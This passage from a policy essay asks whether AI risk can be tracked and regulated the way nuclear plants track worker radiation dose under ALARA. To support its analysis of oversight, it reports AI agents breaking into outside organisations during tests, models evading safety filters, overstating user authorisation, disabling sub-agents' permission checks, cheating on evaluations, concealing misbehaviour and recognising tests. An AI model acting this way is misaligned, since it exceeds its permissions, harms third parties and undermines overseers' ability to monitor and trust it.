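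The proposal could also distort the dose record. Licensees would report only monitoring results above a threshold, and they could choose newer methods of calculating dose without asking for approval. A threshold of 0.1 rem in 2016, for example, would have removed nearly three quarters of the reactor records with a measurable dose, and the collective dose would have appeared to fall although no worker received less. Newer calculation methods can also lower the recorded dose for the same exposure, as they did for uranium at fuel plants.

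The NRC could prevent both problems by continuing to collect every measured dose and by asking licensees that switch methods to report the old and new figures side by side for a few years. Without that overlap, analysts would have to estimate the break in the series, as they did for 1994. The 1994 data allowed a check on that estimate, but a reporting threshold would leave out the small doses, and nobody could add them back.

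## Can the risks of AI systems be tracked the way radiation dose is?

The dose record survived the change of reporting method in 1994 because it kept five features that make a risk easy to track:

- a stable unit, so that analysts can compare a rem received in 1984 with one received in 2024;
- a measurement for each exposed worker;
- compulsory yearly reports from every reactor to one regulator;
- figures that add up, since 10 person-rem at one plant and 10 at another make 20;
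- an agreed factor for turning dose into expected cancer deaths.

The factor is partly a convention, but regulators apply the same one to every plant.

No published measure of AI risk has all five features. The candidates are incident counts, rates of unauthorised actions, capability scores, and companies' ratings of their own models.

### Counting incidents

Regulators worry most about catastrophes, which are too rare for a count to give a useful estimate of the risk. If AI systems cause none in *n* years, the 95 percent upper limit on the yearly rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, so five years without one rule out only rates above 0.6 a year. Radiation protection avoids this problem by measuring dose, which comes before the harm and is far more common.

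Smaller AI incidents happen often enough to count, but it is unclear what should be treated as a single incident. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test run by OpenAI. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Someone compiling a list of incidents could record this as one incident or as 700.

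Developers can also disclose incidents months after they happen. On 30 July, Anthropic, another large developer, disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. A count made in May would have missed at least the earliest of these breaches. The dose record had errors too, such as the one for the Cooper plant in 1991, but Cooper had to report a figure, so there was something to correct. If a developer doesn't notice or disclose an incident, the record has no entry for it.

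### Rates of unauthorised actions

When the use of AI is growing fast, a rate of incidents is more useful than a count because it accounts for the amount of use. Anthropic publishes one in its system cards, the documents it issues with new models to describe their tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, reports on Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of the model. The model occasionally tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to gain access to a service illegitimately. Such cases made up less than 0.01 percent of monitored completions (single outputs from the model).

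This is the nearest published equivalent to a dose rate, and it would allow a similar calculation:

expected incidents = rate per completion × number of completions

At an incident rate of 0.005 percent, 10 million completions would include 500 incidents and 30 million would include 1,500, even though the model was no worse. Collective dose likewise rises when more people do the same job.

However, Anthropic's summary gives only the upper bound, without the number of completions. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again put the figure at below 0.01 percent. The published figure would be the same whether the true rate had fallen from 90 per million to 2 or risen from 2 to 90.

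The two figures may not cover the same behaviour either. For Mythos 5.1, the incidents included overstating what a user had authorised and launching subordinate agents with permission checks switched off. Quality factors put different kinds of radiation on one scale, but there is no agreed way to weigh an evaded filter against a break-in.

It is also hard to know how many incidents the monitoring misses. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. It considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

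A falling rate of detected misbehaviour is ambiguous. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) noted overt cheating and concealment of misbehaviour. It was reassured in one respect, because OpenAI had detected and reported the behaviour and so would probably notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because they might have learned to evade detection. Workers can also falsify dosimeter readings. Japanese newspapers reported in 2012 that a contractor at Fukushima Daiichi had told workers to cover their dosimeters with lead. But a plant can check a suspicious badge reading against the radiation level in the room, while AI developers have no equally independent measurement.

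### Fixed tests

Fixed tests remove some of the ambiguity, because every model faces the same situations. Anthropic's main test is an automated audit that puts models through thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5 scored better than its predecessors in July, and Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. Opus 5.5 then achieved the best scores to date, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). The series covers only three releases in two months. Anthropic also broadened its alignment testing for Opus 5.5 to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, so the scores may not all measure the same things.

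A test is also less useful if models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic found elevated levels of this awareness in Opus 5, though lower than in some other recent models. It used its own code and real working environments to make its audit more realistic, and judged that awareness was unlikely to have undermined the overall conclusions. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Crews at a nuclear plant may also take more care when an inspector is watching, but their badges record their dose whether or not an inspector is there.

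### Capability scores

METR's "time horizon" has the most natural unit of any AI measure, the time a task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. An hour of human work means much the same whichever company built the model.

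With GPT-5.6 Sol the measurement broke down, because the model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden strategy. The result depends on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% range (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
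| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. By comparison, the 1994 change in dose reporting moved the total by about 8 percent. METR regards none of the three figures as robust. Instead, it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

An index that combines many tests depends less on any one of them. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI devised. The method uses all the available results to estimate how difficult each test is and how able each model is. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130. Opus 5 scored 162.1, with a 95 percent range of 158.0 to 167.3, and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, so the two are statistically indistinguishable. Scores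 rose about 32 points in 25 months, and at that pace the range for Opus 5 covers about seven months of progress.

Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models and tests, so old scores shift, though by less than the margin of error. The NRC also revises old figures, but only to correct the data, and the meaning of the rem stays the same.

Tests can also become too easy. Opus 5 passed the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks in Anthropic's suite for AI research, and the company no longer relies on that suite to show that a model is below its risk thresholds. Anthropic also dropped one cybersecurity benchmark because the best models score at or near the maximum. Similarly, a radiation badge that could not record more than 0.1 rem could not distinguish between doses above that level.

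Even a perfect measure of an AI system's capability would correspond to the source term, the radioactive material in a plant's pipes. Workers' dose also depends on shielding and on how long they work nearby. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so they have the same capability but pose different risks. Capability scores therefore cannot show whether a developer's precautions are working.

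### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

Anthropic also publishes an overall rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) gave the first in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic issued another for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and one for Claude Mythos Preview that April, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The latest rating in the table is from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

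| Date | Models | Rating | What the rating covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible | Misaligned actions that contribute substantially to later catastrophes |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Sabotage by AI models |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models | Significant harm from misaligned actions |
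| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview | Significantly harmful outcomes that misaligned actions substantially enable |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | Low | Catastrophic harm from misalignment |

The July and September ratings address the same broad threat of misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, but the outcome they describe changed from "significantly harmful" to "catastrophic". If catastrophic harm is the narrower category, as in ordinary usage, it cannot be more probable than significant harm, so the new wording cannot explain why the rating went up. Anthropic also changed the document it based the rating on, from its April update to its August Risk Report, which covers all its models, including one it has no plans to release.

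When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it gave a different reason for the change, saying the higher rating reflects its increased uncertainty after the recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Opus 5.5 itself did better than Opus 5 on the behavioural audit. The rating also rose for a model that had not changed. Anthropic's July system card described the risk from Fable 5 as very low, and three weeks later its Risk Report put the risk from Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards in some fields, at low.

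Radiation protection records exposure separately from estimates of risk. When estimates of the cancer risk per rem rose in 1987, nobody had to change the doses already on record. Anthropic's rating combines what models did, how well the company's monitoring works and how much the company trusts its own evidence, so a reader cannot tell from the rating alone which of these has changed.

The summaries in both system cards give no probabilities for ratings such as "low." "Low" might mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and two companies could use it differently, so nobody can add the ratings up.

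Independent experts can also read the same evidence differently. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined a different part of Anthropic's February report, which rated the risk from automated research as very low, and concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August rating using only the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on AI research before its release and did not try to assess its alignment.

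### How developers report incidents and share information

Two laws now require developers to report AI incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed.

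The definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries after a theft of model weights or a loss of control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that injured nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, would probably qualify only if it involved such deception.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which sets deadlines ranging from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

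Companies also exchange information voluntarily. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This is more like the reports of operating problems that INPO circulates than like ISOE's database, because the members do not submit a regular figure that outsiders could follow from year to year.

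| System | Coverage | Compulsory? | Comparable figures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REIRS | All US power reactors, including low and zero doses | Yes | Yes, in rem |
| ISOE | Over 91 percent of the world's operating reactors in 2022 | No | Mostly, within one reactor type |
| California's law | Severe incidents at developers above the computing threshold | Yes | Yearly totals without company names |
| EU law | Serious incidents with the most powerful models | Yes | Shared categories, but no required public series |
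| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | No | No regular series |
| Companies' own reports | Whatever each company discloses | Mostly no | Rarely, even within one company |

Companies' own reports can still be frank. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that 133 million exchanges with contractors had run without its bioweapon filters over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The Belgian plants' ISOE report was comparably frank in listing contaminated workers. But the company decides what to publish, and often has a say in what outside evaluators publish. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, and warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

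### Which measures come closest to a usable series?

The rate of unauthorised actions is the closest measure to radiation dose, because it tracks what models do in real use. Developers already have enough data to follow it. If the true rate were 50 per million, detecting a 20 percent fall would take about 175 incidents in the earlier period, or 3.5 million monitored completions. But no exact rate has been published, there are no common definitions or weights for severity, and the measure does not cover customers' use. It also has not been calibrated. Laboratories check dosimeters by exposing them to a known dose, and developers could check their monitoring in the same way by planting test incidents and counting how many it catches. Anthropic already evaluates its monitoring, but planted incidents cannot show how often monitoring misses kinds of behaviour that nobody thought to plant.

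Even with those improvements, nobody knows how to convert the rate into expected harm. Under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, halving a collective radiation dose halves the expected deaths. Anthropic doesn't regard occasional rule-breaking in pursuit of a user's task as a sign of significant catastrophic risk, and if that is right, halving the number of such cases would not halve the risk of catastrophe.

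The time horizon has a better unit and allows comparisons between companies, but it needs longer tasks, a test that models cannot easily cheat on, and some way to account for safeguards. Behavioural audits come closer to measuring risk. To compare audit results over time, a developer would have to keep part of the test secret and unchanged, and run it on both old and new models. To compare companies, every developer would also have to use the same test.

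Unlike the other measures, compulsory incident reports have legal force, but they leave out minor events, which can hide large changes. For example, a register of only the workers with radiation doses above 5 rem would have had no entries in 2004, so it could not have shown that the average reactor's collective dose fell by almost half over the next twelve years.

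## What does the record suggest for a duty on AI developers to keep reducing risk?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the clearest proposal for holding AI developers to a duty to keep reducing risk. The paper is about safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), it has four parts: the objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds.

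Ordinary risk assessment combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The 2026 paper says that if a model had even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear infinite, and so would the risk. It argues that this conundrum "is ameliorated by using the 'ALARP' principle", which lets the people responsible for a risk accept what remains of it if reducing it further would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth.

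The word "grossly" makes ALARP stricter than the NRC's cost formula. The formula would not justify spending $1,000 on the lead blankets that save dose worth $832, but the British test would require a plant to hang them unless the cost were far above the benefit. If "grossly" meant three times the benefit, the plant would have to spend up to about $2,500.

But ALARP does not remove the difficulty with extinction. If the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount, so no cost is disproportionate. Putting a finite value on extinction helps only a little. Eight billion deaths, at the $9.0 million per life in the NRC's calculation, come to $72,000 trillion. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then be worth $72 million, nearly three times what the same method would justify spending to eliminate a year's dose at every American reactor. Cutting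 it by one in a million would be worth $72 billion. Nobody can measure changes that small, so a developer and a regulator who disagreed about them could justify almost any level of spending, including none.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions ALARP and ALARA as established ways of deciding which risks to accept, and contrasts them with practice in AI. Developers mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk, but these don't specify how likely or how severe a harm is. Many also judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline, but they choose different baselines.

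A marginal test can let risk rise gradually. If each developer accepts a model up to 10 percent riskier than the riskiest one available, the accepted risk can reach 2.6 times the original after ten releases, even though every model passed. European transport regulators prevent this with a rule that a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. A duty to keep reducing risk goes further, because it also requires reasonable improvements.

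Other writers borrow from nuclear regulation more broadly. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues for a legal duty of care on frontier developers. Courts usually enforce a duty of care after someone has suffered harm, but inspectors can enforce ALARA while every dose is still below the limit. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews this literature and describes the part on domestic safety rules as "quite optimistic" that AI regulators can build on proven frameworks. The dose record supports a weaker claim, because doses fell a long way under the nuclear framework but nobody has shown how much of the fall the framework caused.

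### What current rules and policies require

Company policies on frontier AI resemble the graded approach that the NRC now wants in place of ALARA. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every policy it studied uses capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop biological weapons. Developers commit to protecting a model's weights from theft and adding safeguards on its use when it approaches a threshold. Below the threshold, the policies give developers little reason to do more.

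| Rule or policy | Main requirement | Duty to keep reducing risk? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Reduce risks as far as technically feasible, until the remaining risk is acceptable | The closest to one, but aimed at uses such as hiring and credit |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Go ahead only if systemic risks are acceptable, judged by tiers the company defines | No general duty past that point |
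| California's law and New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | No |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Publish risk reports and safety roadmaps | No, though the roadmaps set out planned improvements |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025 version) | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm at set capability levels | No |

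The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, which start to apply in December 2027, are stricter than ALARA in one respect, because they require providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" without mentioning cost. Another paragraph limits this duty to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate through design or information. The rules for general-purpose models, which cover the developers discussed here, instead use whether the risk is acceptable as the standard.

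The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is closer to a limit than to a duty to keep reducing risk. The final law, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's in relying on published frameworks and incident reports.

Anthropic has moved away from a fixed commitment. Its May 2025 policy, quoted in *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), made safeguards to "keep risks below acceptable levels" a condition of training or deploying dangerous models. Semafor reported in February 2026 that version 3.0 had dropped the pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. The roadmaps that Anthropic now publishes are more like nuclear plants' five-year dose reduction plans, but no inspector can penalise the company for a weak roadmap.

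British law may already require AI developers to reduce risk. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect anyone affected by their work, including people they do not employ, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Act is not specific to any technology. But no regulator appears to have applied it to the release of a general-purpose AI model, and a court might not accept that it covers harm caused by a distant user.

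Current AI policies lack a measurable limit like the dose limit that accompanies ALARA, and adding a duty to reduce risk would not supply one. Because of the dose limit, a plant cannot give a worker 8 rem in a year and justify it by saying that shielding was too expensive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because the companies use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Without a limit, a developer could release a dangerous model and argue that making it safer would have cost too much.

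### How much would a duty achieve?

The dose record is good evidence that an industry can operate for decades under a duty to keep reducing risk. Under the binding duty, dose per reactor fell by nearly three quarters between 1994 and 2016 while output per reactor rose. Critics fairly reply that operators ran their existing plants better but built very few new ones. The NRC did not quantify the cost to designers, which may matter more for AI than for nuclear power because AI developers design new models several times a year.

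It is hard to show that the duty caused the improvement. Most of the fall in collective dose since 1983, measured in person-rem, came before the duty became binding. Industrial radiographers, who had the duty but faced no rankings or costly outages, improved much less. A similar duty on AI developers would therefore probably achieve most where other pressures already favour safer behaviour.

Such pressures exist for routine misbehaviour. Customers do not want an agent that deletes their files or logs into accounts they never mentioned, so a developer gains by preventing this, much as a plant gained from a robot that shortened an outage. Customers have far less reason to pay for a smaller chance of a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. The Frontier Model Forum does not rank its members by safety, as INPO ranks nuclear plants. The duty would therefore have the least support from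 these pressures against the gravest risks, and the nuclear record offers little reason to expect it to work there alone.

A government could help by carrying out inspections, which NRC staff asked for in 1978, when doses were rising under a recommendation to keep them low. The International Center for Future Generations' *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* contrasts the repeated outside inspections in mature industries with AI, where companies largely govern themselves. The difference has narrowed since California's law took effect, but that law relies mainly on disclosure.

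### When could a developer stop?

Safeguards in AI are likely to bring smaller gains over time, as they did in nuclear plants. If a developer's safety figures stopped improving, a regulator would have to decide whether the developer had done enough or had stopped trying. The dose record can't settle this question for reactors, because it doesn't include the measures that plants rejected or what those measures would have cost.

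An AI regulator could require that information from the start. Developers would log each safeguard they considered, its estimated effect, what it would require in money, computing and time, and the reason for any rejection. Suppose a developer monitors a tenth of its agents' sessions. Each month, monitoring all of them would cost $2 million more and stop an estimated 40 more unauthorised actions, or $50,000 for each action stopped. If the developer rejects this while a competitor pays $200,000 to stop a similar action, the regulator has a reason to ask why. This approach compares companies with one another, so nobody has to put a money value on a catastrophe. It would also show whether the whole industry's spending per incident was falling.

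The main objection is that developers would write the estimates themselves. Specialists at the 1984 Brookhaven meeting complained that ALARA had become paperwork. A log of rejected safeguards could also become paperwork unless an outsider compared the forecasts with the results, as plants compare a job's planned dose with the actual one. Even then, nobody could check the estimate for a safeguard that the developer never adopted.

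Flat results may also mean something different in AI. The radiation source in a nuclear plant shrank as operators removed cobalt, but each new AI model can be more capable than the last, which increases the risk to be controlled. For example, an old model with its original safeguards might take 100 unauthorised actions per million completions in a standard test. A more capable successor might take 300 with those safeguards and 100 with better ones. The published rate would stay at 100, although the new safeguards had prevented two thirds of the actions. To measure that effect, the developer would also have to test the new model with the old safeguards, in a setting where its misbehaviour could do no damage.

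The duty might require very little for some risks because the tools to reduce them do not exist. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that measures against loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, were "vastly underdeveloped" and that companies mostly described open research directions. What was "reasonably achievable" for nuclear plants also depended on the available tools, and a plant in 1980 could not have bought the steam generator robots of 1990. The NRC paid Brookhaven to collect and spread research on dose reduction. An AI duty would need some equivalent, or developers could satisfy it by showing that no better methods are known.

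### Should targets follow the best performer?

A regulator could instead set each year's target at the best result of the year before. This invites the complaint British critics make about a "ratchet", in which good performance becomes the minimum. The effect on developers could be worse than on plants, because a developer can train a model to do well on the audit without making it safer in use. A plant manager who wants a lower collective dose has to weaken the radiation or shorten the work, unless someone tampers with the badges.

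Stricter targets may be easier to justify for software than for radiation work. Crews must hang lead blankets again at every outage, but once one AI company has worked out how to detect a type of unauthorised action, others may be able to copy the method for little more than the cost of running it. More risk reduction then becomes reasonable for every company. The wording of ALARA already allows for this, because licensees must consider the state of technology.

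A regulator could therefore base the target on a method's price and availability rather than on last year's scores. Companies might respond by keeping good methods secret so that regulators would not learn the methods were practical. Paying for published safety research, or protecting companies that share their methods, would reduce that incentive but probably not remove it.

The word "reasonable" can also weaken a duty to reduce risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI's promoters have replaced established risk tolerances with arms-race logic, which justifies faster adoption at lower safety thresholds. ALARA's definition lets licensees consider societal factors and the use of nuclear energy in the public interest. Similar wording in an AI law would let a developer argue that any safeguard that delayed a release was unreasonable because a rival country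 might get ahead. The law could prevent this by listing the factors that count and excluding competitive position, though a government that believed in the race would be unlikely to write it that way.

### Does AI resemble nuclear power in the 1970s or the 1990s?

AI development today is much closer to the US nuclear industry of the 1970s than to that of the 1990s. In the 1970s the industry was growing fast, crews kept facing unplanned repairs, and the duty to keep reducing doses was only a recommendation. In the 1990s the set of reactors was stable, with few new designs, and crews had long experience of the main jobs. AI developers release new models every few months, new kinds of misbehaviour turn up after release, and most commitments are voluntary.

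Total risk can grow with use even when each use gets no riskier. Workers at American nuclear plants received the same dose per megawatt-year in 1978 as in 1969, but the dose per reactor had almost tripled. A duty on AI developers that covered only incidents per completion would miss that kind of growth.

The nuclear industry's best years also suggest that a duty to reduce risk can offset only so much growth in use. Dose per megawatt-year fell by about 13 percent a year between 1980 and 1991. If AI developers cut unauthorised actions per unit of use that fast while use grew by 50 percent a year, the total would still rise by 30 percent a year. To keep the total level, they would have to cut the rate by a third every year. Software can change faster than pipes and valves, so this may be possible, but the dose record has no example of a decline that fast.

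The comparison with the 1970s is weak in one respect, because a developer can withdraw and replace a faulty model within a day, whereas nuclear plants had to keep their equipment for decades. Radioactive cobalt built up in that equipment, which is partly why doses rose in those years. A developer can no longer withdraw a model once it has published the weights, because anyone may hold a copy. Unlike cobalt-60, which decays, those copies become less dangerous only if defences elsewhere improve.

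Safety work can add to risk for a time, as the changes ordered after Three Mile Island did. In AI, the Hugging Face break-in and the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened during security tests. Developers need such tests to find out what their models can do, but a duty to reduce risk should cover testing as well as released products.

### Harms without a record

Radiation dose differs from the gravest AI risks in how often it occurs and how much harm it can do. Reactor workers receive some dose every day, and even a large error in the LNT model would not turn the two or three deaths expected from a year's dose into thousands. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that the possible harm from most human projects is similarly bounded. People can estimate the worst result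 of building a bridge, but leading AI developers discuss human extinction as a possible outcome of AI, and experts disagree widely about how likely it is.

When harm is frequent but limited, a regulator can let firms learn from their results. If a job gives workers too much dose this year, the plant can change how it does that job next year. Firms can't learn this way if the first serious harm is a catastrophe. In that case, a rule that forbids certain systems until the developer proves them safe would be a better main tool than a duty to reduce risk gradually.

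However, AI also causes limited harms that are not rare, such as agents breaking into accounts, and for these the comparison with dose holds up fairly well. A duty to reduce them might also lower the chance of a catastrophe, if a catastrophe would come from the same failures of control that developers see every day. But if it would come from a capability or a deception that has never appeared in the records, the incident figures could improve every year while the risk of catastrophe grew.

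Worker dose has the same limitation within nuclear power, since it does not measure how likely a reactor is to have an accident. A stronger worry is that attention to a measured risk could make an unmeasured one worse. The damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is an obvious case to check for this effect.

### Did worker dose keep inspectors away at Davis-Besse?

On 5 March 2002, staff at Davis-Besse found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. They were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes that pass through the lid, when it tipped over. Boric acid, which PWR operators add to the water to control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through the crack and corroded the steel. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes a cavity that went through 6.63 inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed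 for the purpose, held in the reactor's pressure. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary from the US Department of Energy, notes that workers discovered the cavity by chance.

A duty to reduce dose could in principle cause such a failure. Inspecting and cleaning a reactor's lid exposes workers to radiation, so a plant trying to meet its dose goals might do less of both. In its chapter on the plant's conduct, the task force does not give worker dose as a reason. It attributes the failure to cost, the outage schedule, poor access and a mistaken belief that dry boric acid would do little damage to hot steel.

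The plant's staff could inspect only 50 to 60 percent of the lid because they had to look through small drainage holes. They first proposed cutting larger openings in 1990, but managers put the work off for about a decade, mainly because of its cost. In the 2000 outage, inspectors found so much acid that one described "mountains" of it. Workers removed the washing equipment after the first day and moved the lid back on schedule, with acid still on it. Between 1991 and 2001, the plant's spending on engineering fell by almost 60 percent after inflation.

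None of the account's mentions of radiation protection shows that dose goals stopped an inspection. The 2000 work order told crews to wash the lid until most of the acid was gone or until "directed by HP", which probably means health physics, the radiation protection staff. The task force found no sign that those staff ended the work. In February 2002 the plant also stopped requiring a leak inspection that was done while the reactor was still hot. It cited "industrial safety concerns", a phrase that could include radiation but more naturally suggests heat and steam.

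The third is the most telling. The plant classed removing acid from the lid as decontamination, a routine cleaning job led by radiation protection staff, and not as work important to the reactor's safety. Detailed instructions therefore did not usually apply, and nobody made sure engineers checked the steel underneath for corrosion. Treating the acid as a radiation problem did hide a different danger here, even though nobody was trying to reduce radiation doses.

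The plant's other decisions suggest it was willing to expose workers. Acid from the leaks kept clogging the coolers that control the air temperature around the reactor. Between November 1998 and February 2002, crews went in 28 times to clean them while the reactor was running. The cleaning was one of the highest-dose jobs in the plant's last operating cycle before the discovery. Managers accepted that dose to keep the plant producing electricity, and did not find the leak that made the cleaning necessary.

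Closer attention to dose might even have helped uncover the leak, since asking why the same cleaning job kept exposing workers would have given someone a reason to look for it. The task force recommended that NRC inspectors learn to assess the dose from repetitive tasks, as a possible sign of an underlying fault.

The plant's leakage limit also worked badly on its own. The plant had to shut down if unidentified leaks of reactor water exceeded 1 gallon a minute. By 1999 leakage had reached three to five times its earlier average, even after repairs to a faulty valve, but it stayed below the limit, and the rules did not address the increase. A duty to keep leakage as low as reasonably achievable would have required the plant to explain it. AI policies that act only at a capability threshold have the same weakness, since a developer may watch a worrying trend for months without having to act.

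Regulators also disagreed about why the plant had been running. In 2001 the NRC asked plants at high risk of cracked nozzles to inspect them by 31 December, but it let Davis-Besse continue until 16 February 2002. The agency's Inspector General concluded that it did so in large part to spare the owner money. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, rejected this on behalf of the commissioners, saying that the expert staff had agreed unanimously that there was no significant safety concern. Neither side mentioned worker dose. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the decision lacked credibility and that the NRC had underestimated the risk (GAO, 2004).

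Meserve pointed out in the staff's defence that the cracks were within the range they had predicted. The corrosion was the greater danger, but their analysis of the nozzles left it out, even though more than 30 years of reports on acid damage were available at the time. AI developers have no such history to consult, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of them score near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks.
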